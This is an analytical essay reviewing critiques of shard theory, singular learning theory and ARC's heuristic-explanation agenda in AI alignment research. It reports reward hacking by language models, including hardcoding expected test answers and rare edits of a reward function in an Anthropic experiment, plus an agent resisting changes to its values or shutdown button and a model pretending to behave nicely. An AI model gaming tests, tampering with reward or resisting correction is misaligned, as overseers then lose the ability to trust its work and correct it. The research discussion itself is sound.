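This doesn't make the robot safe. Pope said it would probably still want to control the button, to stop people from changing its values in ways it didn't like.

Turner also faced an objection based on theorems showing that some learning algorithms are certain to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replied that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. For example, a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

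Lawrence Chan, one of the three critics who examined natural abstractions, restated shard theory as nine claims in December 2022 and gave his opinion of each. Nate Soares thought the restatement valuable enough to offer him $3,000 for it. Chan agreed that agents don't always pursue reward, but he thought training would push them in that direction. He argued that a robot trained on only one task could end up caring about any of the many things that correlate with reward. As developers train a system on more tasks, fewer things match the reward perfectly, so training will favour a system that pursues reward directly over one that pursues an imperfect match and scores lower. Chan therefore considered "agents maximise reward" a decent first approximation, much as Newton's mechanics approximates Einstein's.

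Turner answered that a record of past rewards fits a huge number of goals, including bizarre ones such as "human approval until next year, and something else after that". Training can't favour one goal over another if both have produced the same behaviour so far. Turner's second answer was that training can reinforce only what an agent actually does. Wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring, but no series of mutations produces them. Similarly, if a glitch in a game gives a million points for an exact sequence of 300 moves, a player that never stumbles on the sequence never learns it. Agents therefore often fail to maximise reward even during training.

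Turner's second answer refutes the claim that training must find the best possible policy. Chan's argument needs only the weaker claim that reward-seeking appears at some point and scores higher than the alternatives, which the wolf example doesn't rule out. Turner's first answer weakens Turner's own position as well as Chan's, because if training can't distinguish between goals that agree on past data, it can't eliminate reward-seeking either.

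Steven Byrnes added that developers don't want systems that chase reward, and would redesign the training if they saw it happen. Chan replied that developers who use a second measure to decide when to stop training are, in effect, selecting for the sum of the two measures. Turner thought this greatly overstated the effect, because choosing the best of 12 finished training runs provides at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of selection, far too few to specify a goal.

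Turner's and Chan's estimates were closer than the title of Turner's essay suggests. Turner saw a roughly 2–5% chance that agents would decide primarily on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, but about a 60% chance that they would care about reward for its own sake at least somewhat. Chan thought it quite likely, though nowhere near inevitable, that systems would show reward-hacking behaviour by default.

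### The diamond problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, had posed the problem of designing an AI that definitely maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. Diamond is easy to specify, so the problem isolates the difficulty of giving a mind any chosen goal. Turner proposed a solution based on shard theory. Developers would first train a system to model the world and imitate people, then give it a series of tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. After each task, the system would be allowed near a diamond and receive reward. It should develop a diamond shard, and once it could understand its own training, it would protect that shard.

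Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that tasks about diamonds alone would never teach the system to think, while tasks that did require thinking would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks already required thinking, and that he didn't mind if the system had other values too. Soares also expected the system to acquire values that only resemble a liking for diamond, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner called this one of his main worries, but asked why these values should replace a liking for diamond rather than accompany it. He thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably fix the problem.

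Soares and Turner disagreed most about what happens when the system reflects on its own motives. Soares pointed out that human values are full of conflicts and that the stronger motive doesn't always prevail. Somebody may love mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection give up the mockery. Nothing in Turner's plan showed that the system's desire for diamonds would prevail in such a conflict. Turner replied that an agent that makes decisions mainly on the basis of diamonds will reject any change to its values that would lead to fewer diamonds.

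Turner's reply is sound for an agent that already decides mainly on the basis of diamonds. But Soares had asked how a bundle of shards, many of them unrelated to diamonds, becomes such an agent. One reader suggested that shards for doing science or gaining power would have an advantage, because they are most closely tied to planning and the planner does the reflecting. The agent might then treat its diamond shard as a quirk to plan around, the way most people treat an urge to eat ice cream. Soares's objection stands on this point, and Turner conceded that the process needed much more serious thought, including a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values form.

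Another reader tried to answer him with human evolution. The reader argued that natural selection trained people to leave descendants and in the process gave them curiosity, a sex drive and many other motives, yet people still have children. A third reader replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children and spend the resources on other interests. A birth rate below replacement also eventually leaves no descendants. The reader who had brought up evolution answered that Soares's institute predicts something much more extreme, that an AI trained to care about people would almost certainly not care about them at all.

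The fertility evidence suggests that a value can survive greater intelligence while losing much of its influence. If so, a plan to build a pure diamond maximiser would fail, and Soares's last objection was that Turner had answered an easier problem than the one posed. But Turner considered pure maximisation an unnatural goal that nobody should have chosen as a test. He only needed an AI that keeps some care for people, and the fertility evidence is a weaker argument against that.

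### The choices developers would have to make

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, imagined using the same method to give an AI good values instead of a liking for diamonds. In *Shard theory alignment requires magic*, he used "magic" to mean steps that nobody yet knows how to do. Developers would have to choose a training curriculum and a reward signal. The system can learn rules that never refer to people if the tasks are too simple, and it gets stuck on poor shortcuts if they are too hard. For example, a chess beginner who plays only against a top program and earns a point for each piece captured will learn to trade pieces but not to win.

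Steiner also argues that the timing of reflection matters. A system that starts to reflect too early will lock in crude goals, while one that starts too late will already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Developers would have to know when they wanted the lock-in to happen and how to cause it.

Turner disliked the title, because most readers would take it to mean that shard theory needed miracles, and said he had raised many of the same open problems himself. More substantially, he argued that these choices might not matter much. If value formation is robust, a wide range of reasonable curricula would produce an AI that cares about people, and this could be true even though nobody can yet be confident of it. Steiner asked how anyone would find out. He added that a process can be robust only to some range of choices, and that developers who understand learning poorly might choose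 from outside that range without realising it.

In the same discussion, a self-described fan of shard alignment thought that almost any set of human-friendly values would be enough to avoid catastrophe, that developers could refine the curriculum as they went, and that experiments on reflection were already possible. Steiner said he would be surprised if those experiments could predict when an agent will start acting to preserve its goals.

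Chan had some evidence on this dispute from small transformer networks, which can learn to add numbers on a clock face by combining waves of a few frequencies. He trained four such networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting point. Three settled on four main frequencies and the fourth on three, and the frequencies themselves also differed. A simpler type of network used up to 50. This difference between network types counts against a claim he had heard from some shard theorists, that a system's values depend much more on its training data than on its architecture. But the evidence is indirect, because these networks have no values and all of them learned to add. It shows that the same training can produce different internal mechanisms. Steiner wanted a science of reinforcement learning to establish whether such differences would lead to different values.

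Steiner's criticism correctly describes what was missing, but it doesn't show that the missing steps are difficult. He agreed that alignment by this route might be easy for someone with the textbook from the future.

### Brains and genes

Shard theory's account of the brain came largely from Steven Byrnes, who had argued that most of the brain learns from scratch, guided by a smaller set of innate circuits. One commenter called shard theory mostly a "sexy name" for Byrnes's ideas. Turner acknowledged an enormous debt to Byrnes and knew of no neuroscience on which they disagreed, though he said shard theory places more emphasis on how competing motives interact. Because the theory draws so heavily on Byrnes's work, his agreement is not independent support for its account of people.

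Byrnes did defend that account against one criticism. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The heritability of human values* that genes explain much of the variation in people's values, and that this contradicts a theory in which values come from reward and experience. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes says he firmly believes both that personality depends substantially on genes and little on upbringing, and that people's goals and preferences develop through reinforcement learning during their lives. Genes can influence what a person learns without encoding it. For example, mathematical ability is probably heritable, yet nobody thinks the genome stores algebra. Genes might change how fast some part of the brain learns or how its neurons are first wired.

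Heritability alone therefore doesn't refute shard theory, but Byrnes did want some corrections. He wrote that the innate reward function changes as people grow up, most obviously when sex drive increases at puberty, so an account of how a person's values formed needs to include when those changes happen. He also complained repeatedly that Pope and Turner used the word "values" where he would say "desires". A smoker who wishes she could quit desires a cigarette but doesn't value smoking. Shard theory's mechanism explains her craving fairly well, but to explain her wish to quit, it needs an account of reflection, which Soares had also found missing.

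Byrnes's corrections also weaken shard theorists' argument from people to machines, which treats humans as proof that reward can produce humane values. But human reward circuitry evolved over a long time, and shard theory doesn't explain how it works. Developers could copy the general method and still not know which rewards to give.

### Definitions and risky predictions

Chan's most basic complaint was that he couldn't tell what a shard was. He found no precise definition and no procedure for locating shards in a neural network or in himself. Another commentator thought researchers were so far mostly developing a language in which someone might later state a theory. He said this can be valuable, and gave the example of the diagrams and notation that let statisticians make clear claims about cause and effect.

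Readers also noticed that shard theorists had said little about how simple shards develop into complex ones. In the theory, a shard begins training as a rule such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", but by the end of training, shards negotiate with one another over how to run the future.

Proponents answered that the theory does restrict what can happen, because a shard can explain an action only if past reinforcement built the shard and the context activates it. This is a real restriction, but it excludes little unless researchers know which computations were active when the reward arrived. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, for example, Turner asked why a robot that always picks up rubbish in a blue room doesn't learn to care about blue walls. He meant that thoughts about reward are no more likely to take hold than thoughts about walls. But he had no rule for predicting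 whether the robot would come to care about rubbish, bins or walls, so the theory in this form could accommodate any of them.

Making a risky prediction would mean using the record of an agent's training to predict, before anyone tested the agent, what trade-offs it would make. Chan suggested looking for shards in small agents that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained in 2022 to show how a system can learn the wrong goal.

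### The maze experiment

Turner and his colleagues did study one of those agents, the cheese-seeking maze network described earlier. They set values by hand in the channels that tracked the cheese, and also replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded when the network was run on a different maze. Both methods partly controlled where the network went. This is much better evidence than watching the network's behaviour, because it shows that the channels influence that behaviour and don't only track the cheese.

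The evidence for competing, context-dependent goals is weaker. Predictions based on the team's distance measures avoided only a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing "cheese". If the network had a single fixed goal, its choice would not depend on distance. But an agent with one utility function that values both the cheese and the corner, and discounts both by distance, would also go to the cheese more often when it was close.

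The best evidence against that simpler account is that the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even if a wall was in the way, as if seeing the cheese nearby had activated a shard. For an efficient planner, only the number of steps to the cheese should matter. A critic could still explain this result without shards, because the network processes images through layers of local filters and may fail to distinguish straight-line distance from walking distance.

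The ease of redirecting the network is also ambiguous evidence for shard theory. If changing a single value can send the network somewhere new, it may store its current destination in something like a slot. That would fit one general navigation system with a replaceable goal at least as well as it fits many separate influences. Langosco and colleagues had also already shown that agents of this type learn the wrong goal, so most alignment researchers expected some result of this kind without needing shard theory.

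The experiment couldn't test Turner's claim about reward, because the network had no way to learn that a reward signal existed or to interfere with it.

### Reward hacking in language models

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning heavily on language models, and the models had become known for reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a function might skip the work and insert the exact answers that the automatic tests checked for. People began asking Turner whether this refuted his essay.

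Turner thinks it hasn't, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model that inserts the expected answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the test, which he calls specification gaming. A reward optimizer, as he defined it in 2022, would pursue the reward signal itself and would, for instance, overwrite the code that calculates it. Turner says almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then a chance to edit its own reward function. Claude edited the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

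The distinction matches what Turner wrote in 2022, so he didn't invent it later to defend the essay. But the Anthropic result covers only tampering, and Turner acknowledges that a model could act for the sake of reward without tampering. He knows of no reliable test for this. When a model's written reasoning mentions getting a higher reward, the model may be pursuing reward, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. The evidence so far therefore hasn't shown that models pursue reward, but it doesn't rule this out.

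Even if Turner is right about the model's motives, the distinction also offers developers only limited reassurance. Chan's objection was about systems that learn to score well by any available means, and a coding model that games its tests behaves that way.

Some critics go further and say the essay never applied to language models. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting it to one family of reinforcement learning methods, which one commenter called narrow and largely obsolete. This criticism is only partly fair, because the note names PPO, which developers have used widely on language models. A better objection is that the essay assumed a system with no knowledge of reward when reinforcement begins. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, including descriptions of AI systems that will do anything to get it.

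Turner now accepts this objection and has withdrawn the argument that depended on the assumption. This matters because, in his original account, reward strengthens the thoughts that precede it, so if a model already thinks about how to earn reward, training can make earning reward its goal. He also suspects that models may come to act like the reward-obsessed AIs described in their training data, and he thinks developers could deliberately train a reward optimizer fairly easily. For these reasons he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

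This time he specified what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a system that, across varied situations, chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The system would have to do both without being trained or told to. He also made a stricter prediction about whether such behaviour could come from reinforcement alone. One way to refute it would be to repeat the result with a model whose training data included nothing about AI.

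## Critiques of developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability began with a large body of proven mathematics, which natural abstractions and shard theory lacked. Its critics accept Watanabe's theorems but dispute whether the theorems explain much about the networks people actually train, and whether the measurements built on them are accurate or useful.

### The free energy argument

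A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of a network's weights. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts that probability as data arrive. Each region of similar settings has a free energy, which is lower when the region is more probable. For the region around a particular solution, Watanabe showed that after n examples the free energy is roughly

F ≈ nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss per example, λ is its local learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural. The remaining terms grow no faster than log log n.

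The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. If λ is 10, halving the tolerance for how far the loss can be above its minimum leaves only about one in 2¹⁰, or a thousand, of the nearby settings that were within it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore describe λ as the number of bits of information needed to get twice as close to the best weights. If the data fix all d parameters of a model, λ is d/2. But if the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ for the two parameters together is ½ instead of 1.

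Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.52 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate but complicated one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. After 1,000 examples, the simple solution's free energy is 520 + 69 = 589 and the complicated one's is 500 + 207 = 707, so the learner strongly favors the simple solution. After 20,000 examples, the totals are 10,499 and 10,297, so the learner favors the complicated one. The switch happens at about 9,118 examples, when 0.02n = 20 log n. Halving the difference in loss would delay it until about 19,800 examples.

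The change is also abrupt. The simple solution is more than 7,000 times as probable as the complicated one 500 examples before the crossing, and the complicated one is favored by about the same odds 500 examples after it. The theory therefore suggests phase transitions, in which a steady increase in data can suddenly change the preferred solution.

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the loss. To apply the argument to these networks, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that a network trained for more steps resembles a Bayesian learner given more data. If so, stopping training before the crossing could leave a simple but misaligned solution in place.

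### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, attended a workshop on singular learning theory in June 2023. That November he published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), which is mainly about why networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits usually recognises new digits too. Yet networks can also learn random labels, so they must be able to represent many functions that fit the training images but fail on new ones.

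Some introductions to the theory on LessWrong seemed to explain why neural networks generalise: learning favours solutions with a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions tend to generalise. One, by Liam Carroll, was titled *Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor*.

Skalse objected that a low λ needn't mean a simple function, because λ depends on how a model encodes functions in its parameters. In his example, a model learns polynomials whose x⁴ coefficient is a single parameter but whose constant term is a product of five. Given one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, the most plausible guess is the constant function f(x) = 1. Skalse argued that the theory would favour f(x) = x⁴, because more of the model's parameters can then vary without changing the function.

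The example doesn't quite work. One commenter objected that the constant solution also leaves 14 of the model's 15 dimensions free. Every solution does, because there is only one equation to satisfy and changing the coefficient of x⁴ always changes the prediction at x = 1. If all the data come from that point, every solution has a λ of ½, so the theory doesn't rank any of them above the others.

His point does hold for a different formula, f(x) = (1 + a³)x⁴ + b³. Setting a and b to 0 gives x⁴, while setting a to −1 and b to 1 gives the constant. Near x⁴, the loss grows only as the sixth power of small changes in a and b, so λ is ⅓ there and ½ at the constant. As data accumulate at x = 1, the theory therefore favours x⁴, the more complicated function.

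Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the agenda's leading researchers, hadn't worked out the coefficients in Skalse's example but agreed that some model would behave as Skalse described. He replied that λ measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights in one particular model, and was never supposed to measure how complicated a function is in itself.

Murfet then separated two puzzles. He thought the theory came close to resolving how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise so well on real data. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet said he had met people who believed the theory had solved the second puzzle, and he called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair. He saw the theory's value in understanding phase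 transitions and the structure that emerges during training, and Skalse agreed that it would probably help there.

Skalse overstated his case when he wrote that the theory abstracts away from how a model's parameters encode functions. A professor at the University of Amsterdam pointed out that λ depends on this encoding, and that the theory does predict a Bayesian learner's average error on new data, which is about λ/n for large n. More accurately, the theory takes the encoding as given and doesn't explain why the encoding in neural networks suits real problems.

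Jesse Hoogland, the first author of the agenda's founding post, thought the polynomial was a pathological case because the same freedom to vary the parameters exists everywhere in the model. In a neural network, that freedom depends on the function. If a network approximates a curve with straight segments and two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. A function with fewer bends therefore leaves more freedom and should have a lower λ. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in them, but he pointed out that neither claim follows from the theory.

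Another commenter sketched how a proof might go. If a three-neuron network generated the data, a four-neuron network has a spare neuron whose weights can vary, which lowers λ. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles the output of small networks. The assumption may be reasonable, but the need for it shows that explaining generalisation requires a premise about the world as well as theorems about learning.

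Skalse's own explanation was that the encoding in neural networks favours simple functions, so most settings of the weights that fit the data generalise well. He argued that this premise makes the machinery of singular learning theory unnecessary. But a reader replied that nearly any simple encoding disfavours very complicated functions, including encodings that generalise badly, such as ordinary polynomials. Skalse's account therefore doesn't explain why neural networks do better than other models either.

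### Gradient descent and finite data

A more common objection is that gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning. Skalse, who had worked on evidence that training a network gives much the same result as drawing random weights until they fit the data, rejected this objection. Murfet thought the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning was probably larger than Skalse did. Another commenter agreed with Murfet and cited small networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner would also memorise occasionally, and asked whether real networks do so more often than the theory predicts.

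This objection still stands. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis, not a theorem, though they count their own experiments as further support. The small-network experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite is only one case.

Skalse's other main objection was that Watanabe's results describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Classical learning theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise given enough data, so the interesting question is what happens with less. He added that the limit can mislead, using the example of a loss equal to the smaller of |x| and |y|. This loss is zero along two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is the most degenerate point, but a random walk through the low-loss region spends little of its time there. Watanabe's theorem assumes a smoother loss function,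 which is flatter near the crossing, so a random walk tends to get stuck there. Many real networks use components with sharp corners, so Skalse doubted that the most degenerate points dominate in practice.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has also worked with the theory, made a related criticism in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He argued that networks have so many parameters that, with finite data, the error in Watanabe's formula could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The formula also needs the degeneracy to be exact in the limit of infinite data.

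Murfet regarded this as a question for experiment. His group had found that the formula worked surprisingly well with relatively little data in small models, but he left open whether it would be useful for large language models. In the worked example above, neglecting a difference of 10 between the two free energies would move the crossing by only about 560 examples, but an error that grows exponentially with the number of parameters would make the calculation worthless.

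### Phase transitions in small models

Even some sympathetic readers didn't see why transitions mattered so much. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a dialogue with a researcher who hoped to build an alignment plan on the theory, kave didn't understand why people found them exciting. Others worried, as Timaeus did, that transitions might be rare.

The best evidence that such stages exist is the work that used the learning coefficient to divide a language model's training into stages. The model was a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads (the components that move information between words), trained on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. Carroll explained that the researchers could locate the stages from the loss landscape without knowing what the model was learning. This answers the objection that the coefficient might not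 register real changes, but only for one small model.

Evidence from a larger model gives less support to the idea that models learn through brief transitions. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. They found that the model learned to close nested brackets only partially and gradually. They also measured how sharply the loss curves around each of the model's 144 components. The curvature of nearly all the components rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs. Brief transitions in separate parts of the network would not normally produce that pattern. A study of one skill can't establish how common transitions are, but it shows that a large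 model can acquire a recognisable ability without an obvious transition.

The agenda's later work depends less on transitions. Wang and Murfet tried to control what forms in a network by changing its training data, a method they call patterning. They first sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones. If the settings that do worse on a training example also tend to raise some internal quantity, then counting that example more heavily in training should lower the quantity. They call this predicted response a susceptibility. After measuring it for every example, they can calculate which changes to the data should produce the internal change they want.

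They tested the method on the same 3-million-parameter design, targeting the induction heads, which complete repeated phrases. When they gave no weight to the examples the method identified, the heads almost entirely failed to form. When they quadrupled the weight of those examples, the heads formed earlier, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. The intervention worked, but many of the examples were themselves repeated phrases. A sceptic would expect a model not to learn to complete repeated phrases if it gets no credit for doing so.

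Their other experiment is a better test of the theory. Small transformers had to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but two rules fit their training data perfectly. One rule checks the nesting, while the other checks only whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Wang and Murfet added examples that they predicted would raise the nesting rule's λ. It rose, while the counting rule's λ barely changed. They then trained 100 new models on the altered data, and every one learned the counting rule. The models' average accuracy on strings where the two rules give different answers fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

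They also tried to push models towards nesting by raising the counting rule's λ. This time λ fell for both rules, and much further for nesting. Average accuracy rose to 0.497, so the new data had the desired effect, but for a reason the researchers hadn't predicted. They suggest that their changes were too large for a method that assumes very small ones. In both cases the models moved towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's, as the free energy argument implies. But the researchers could not yet reliably predict how changing the data would affect λ.

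### Reliability at a larger scale

Nobody can check an estimate of λ for a large network against the true value, because mathematicians know it only for simple models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ even for three-layer networks, partly because an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known value. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that λ is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss. Networks usually aren't at one during training.

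Researchers therefore estimate λ by adding noise to the weights, letting them drift near their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. Ji and colleagues found that, under standard settings, this procedure moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate described a region well away from the trained model. Holding the weights more tightly didn't help, because the result then mostly reflected how tightly the researchers chose to hold them.

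Ji and colleagues measured the geometry again using only changes that left the predictions nearly intact. They also identified 26 components that mattered for closing brackets, by removing each component's output in turn and running several other tests. The identification looks sound. When they erased the information about open brackets from the components that tracked it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random information of the same size made almost no difference.

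At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage caused by removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. This is the best independent evidence that the coefficient reflects what a component does in a model of this size. But on brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the responsible components, the correlation fell to 0.16. The test also covered only one model and one artificial task, so it only partly answers the objection about scale.

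### Comparison with simpler tools

Singular learning theory is supposed to capture features of the loss landscape that ordinary curvature misses. Researchers have long judged the importance of parameters by Fisher information, the usual measure of curvature, which is based on how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights move. Ji and colleagues calculated how much the theory's learning coefficient added to this measure. At one representative setting, the leading correction beyond curvature was about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate close to the trained weights was therefore almost entirely a count of the directions in which the loss curves steeply.

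An even simpler measurement tracked the importance of components better. Ji and colleagues calculated how sensitive the predictions were to slightly scaling a component's output up or down. Changes in this sensitivity during training had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the damage from removing the component. The correlation for total curvature was 0.51, and much of that came from the trend that all components shared. The comparison slightly favors the sensitivity measurement, because scaling an output slightly is close to partly removing it. Still, someone who only wants to know which components matter has little reason to estimate a learning coefficient.

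The standard procedure's estimates rose as the model learned to represent the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket (correlation 0.46), a change that the local measurements missed. So weights that move too far may still carry some information about learning. But the procedure didn't identify the components responsible, which limits its use for explaining how the model works.

Susceptibilities may be more useful than the coefficient alone. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) measured them for 780,000 pieces of text in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and found 510 groups of text to which the model's components responded in similar ways. One group contained words such as "thus" and "therefore", and another opening brackets in mathematical functions. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. About half matched features found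 in a model five times larger by a sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool for identifying interpretable patterns in a network's activity. The overlap is good evidence that the groups are real. The unmatched groups could be patterns the autoencoder missed, but the lack of a match doesn't show this, particularly because the two methods were applied to different models.

The agenda's most practical test came in September 2026 with *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The researchers, based at Resolution after its merger with Timaeus, applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models tend to prefer answers that are long or heavily formatted. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this bias by having the model choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In its hard cases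 the incorrect answer has the more attractive style, and in its easy cases the correct one does.

Reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the hard cases from 42.4% to 56.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the easy cases fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had targeted some decline on the easy cases, since a model that ignores style should lose the help that style gives it there. With more detailed targets, they gained 10.2 points on the hard cases and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. That loss matters somewhat because they had calculated the new weights from RM-Bench, the same benchmark on which they measured the gains.

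The experiment answers the complaint that the agenda's methods work only on toy models. Doubts about sampling also apply less to it, because the researchers retrained the reward model and measured the effect. The data weights they calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a model from another family.

The result doesn't show that patterning is better than the alternatives. SteerRM, a method based on sparse autoencoders, had improved accuracy on the hard cases by 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 at best, without retraining. SteerRM was tested on a different reward model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but patterning has no clear advantage in accuracy.

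Patterning's more distinctive benefit is that it connects a fault to particular training examples. The first reweighting made the model much worse at recognising good answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the cause with a further experiment and used it to refine their targets. Other tools can also connect behaviour to data. Influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions, are decades old, and in 2025 Kreer and colleagues developed a Bayesian version that draws on singular learning theory. Wang and Murfet describe patterning as closely related, but targeting a network's internal structure. However, the reward-model experiment targeted benchmark losses, which is much closer to what influence functions already do.

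## Critiques of heuristic explanations

The most detailed criticism of ARC's agenda came from David Matolcsi, who worked on it as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had become very sceptical that the agenda could succeed. In 2025 he published three posts on the obstacles he saw. ARC supported him while he wrote them and recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

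Matolcsi knew the unpublished thinking that outside critics had to guess at. But he admitted that he had never fully understood the views of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of the agenda, and that his posts probably misrepresented some of those views. If he couldn't reconstruct the plan after more than a year as a full-time researcher, parts of it were probably still vague.

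ARC has since revised the plan. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and answered many of the points in Matolcsi's first post, calling ARC's new positions bolder and more falsifiable. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

### An explanation for everything

ARC's plan starts from the no-coincidence principle, which in its full form is that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement, if written in the right formal language. Statements about a neural network's behavior are mathematical statements, so ARC hoped to build an explanation alongside the network. While one automatic process trained the network, another would search for an explanation that scored well on some measure of quality, using a manageable fraction of the compute needed for training. People wouldn't be able to read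 the explanation, but other programs could use it to estimate the probability of rare failures and detect tampering.

Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, explained in 2026 why the search has to happen during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it does to its inputs. If a finished network were scrambled like this, studying its weights would not reveal its structure, but someone who had watched the structure form could still know what it was. Matolcsi raised a practical problem with this requirement, asking what ARC would do if a company only wanted to adjust a model it had trained years earlier. He thought ARC might have to ask the company to start again from scratch, and nothing in the revised plan avoids this.

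Matolcsi also doubted the principle itself. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such grids to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for why they should. They must therefore believe that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation. Matolcsi called this an awkward belief to have at the foundation of an alignment agenda.

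Christiano argues for the principle from the historical record, in which people have almost always managed to explain surprising results from calculations and simulations eventually. He considers the principle very likely to be true, but he thinks ARC takes a much bigger risk in also assuming that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found and explained their puzzles by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour than they ever have, and nobody has shown that a similar search can find the explanations.

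Dmitry Vaintrob, who had compared ARC's plan to Wolfram's physics, questioned the kind of explanation ARC was looking for. He understood heuristic arguments as a way of deciding which parts of a system to treat as noise or as independent of one another. He thought this was worth studying but saw no evidence that it was the natural way to describe everything a network does. For example, nobody at ARC had proposed an independence assumption that would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in an image network.

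Jacob Hilton of ARC replied by separating stronger and weaker versions of the idea. He was comfortable defending the claim that explanations should be mathematical rather than stories for people to read, because an advanced AI may have concepts for which people have no words. He called independence a reasonable best guess that ARC shouldn't be too attached to. This is a substantial concession, because independence had distinguished ARC's approach from other mathematical ones. He also thought ARC had spent too long on a still narrower version, which listed formal properties that any good estimator should have. Hilton said he would look for concrete cases to test ARC's intuitions.

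### Brute facts

Matolcsi accepted that explanations of a network must stop at some brute facts, but saw no principled way to decide where. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would have to cover the 2008 election and its causes, which are not in the network, so anyone studying the network must take it as a brute fact that one word usually followed the other in the training data. But if "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" also counted as a brute fact, the explanation would be useless, because it would fit a model that was only pretending. He thought the project was most likely to fail on this problem, and recalled that the team often put off its hardest questions until it had dealt with this one.

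At the time, ARC hoped that a search with a limited budget, scored by how much each part of the behaviour mattered, would identify what needed explaining. Matolcsi gave the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. The search might therefore use up its budget rediscovering Newton's work, which the model never used, before it reached anything related to deception. He doubted that ARC could solve this by explaining only the model's own reasoning. People have many psychological patterns that they can't explain in themselves, and he expected AI systems to be similar.

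ARC also considered using a catastrophe detector, a trustworthy but slow program that checks whether an action would be catastrophic. If the search only had to explain why the detector so rarely raises an alarm, it might focus on the parts of the model that matter for safety. Matolcsi saw the appeal but said ARC had no actual plan for tracing the detector's outputs back to those parts.

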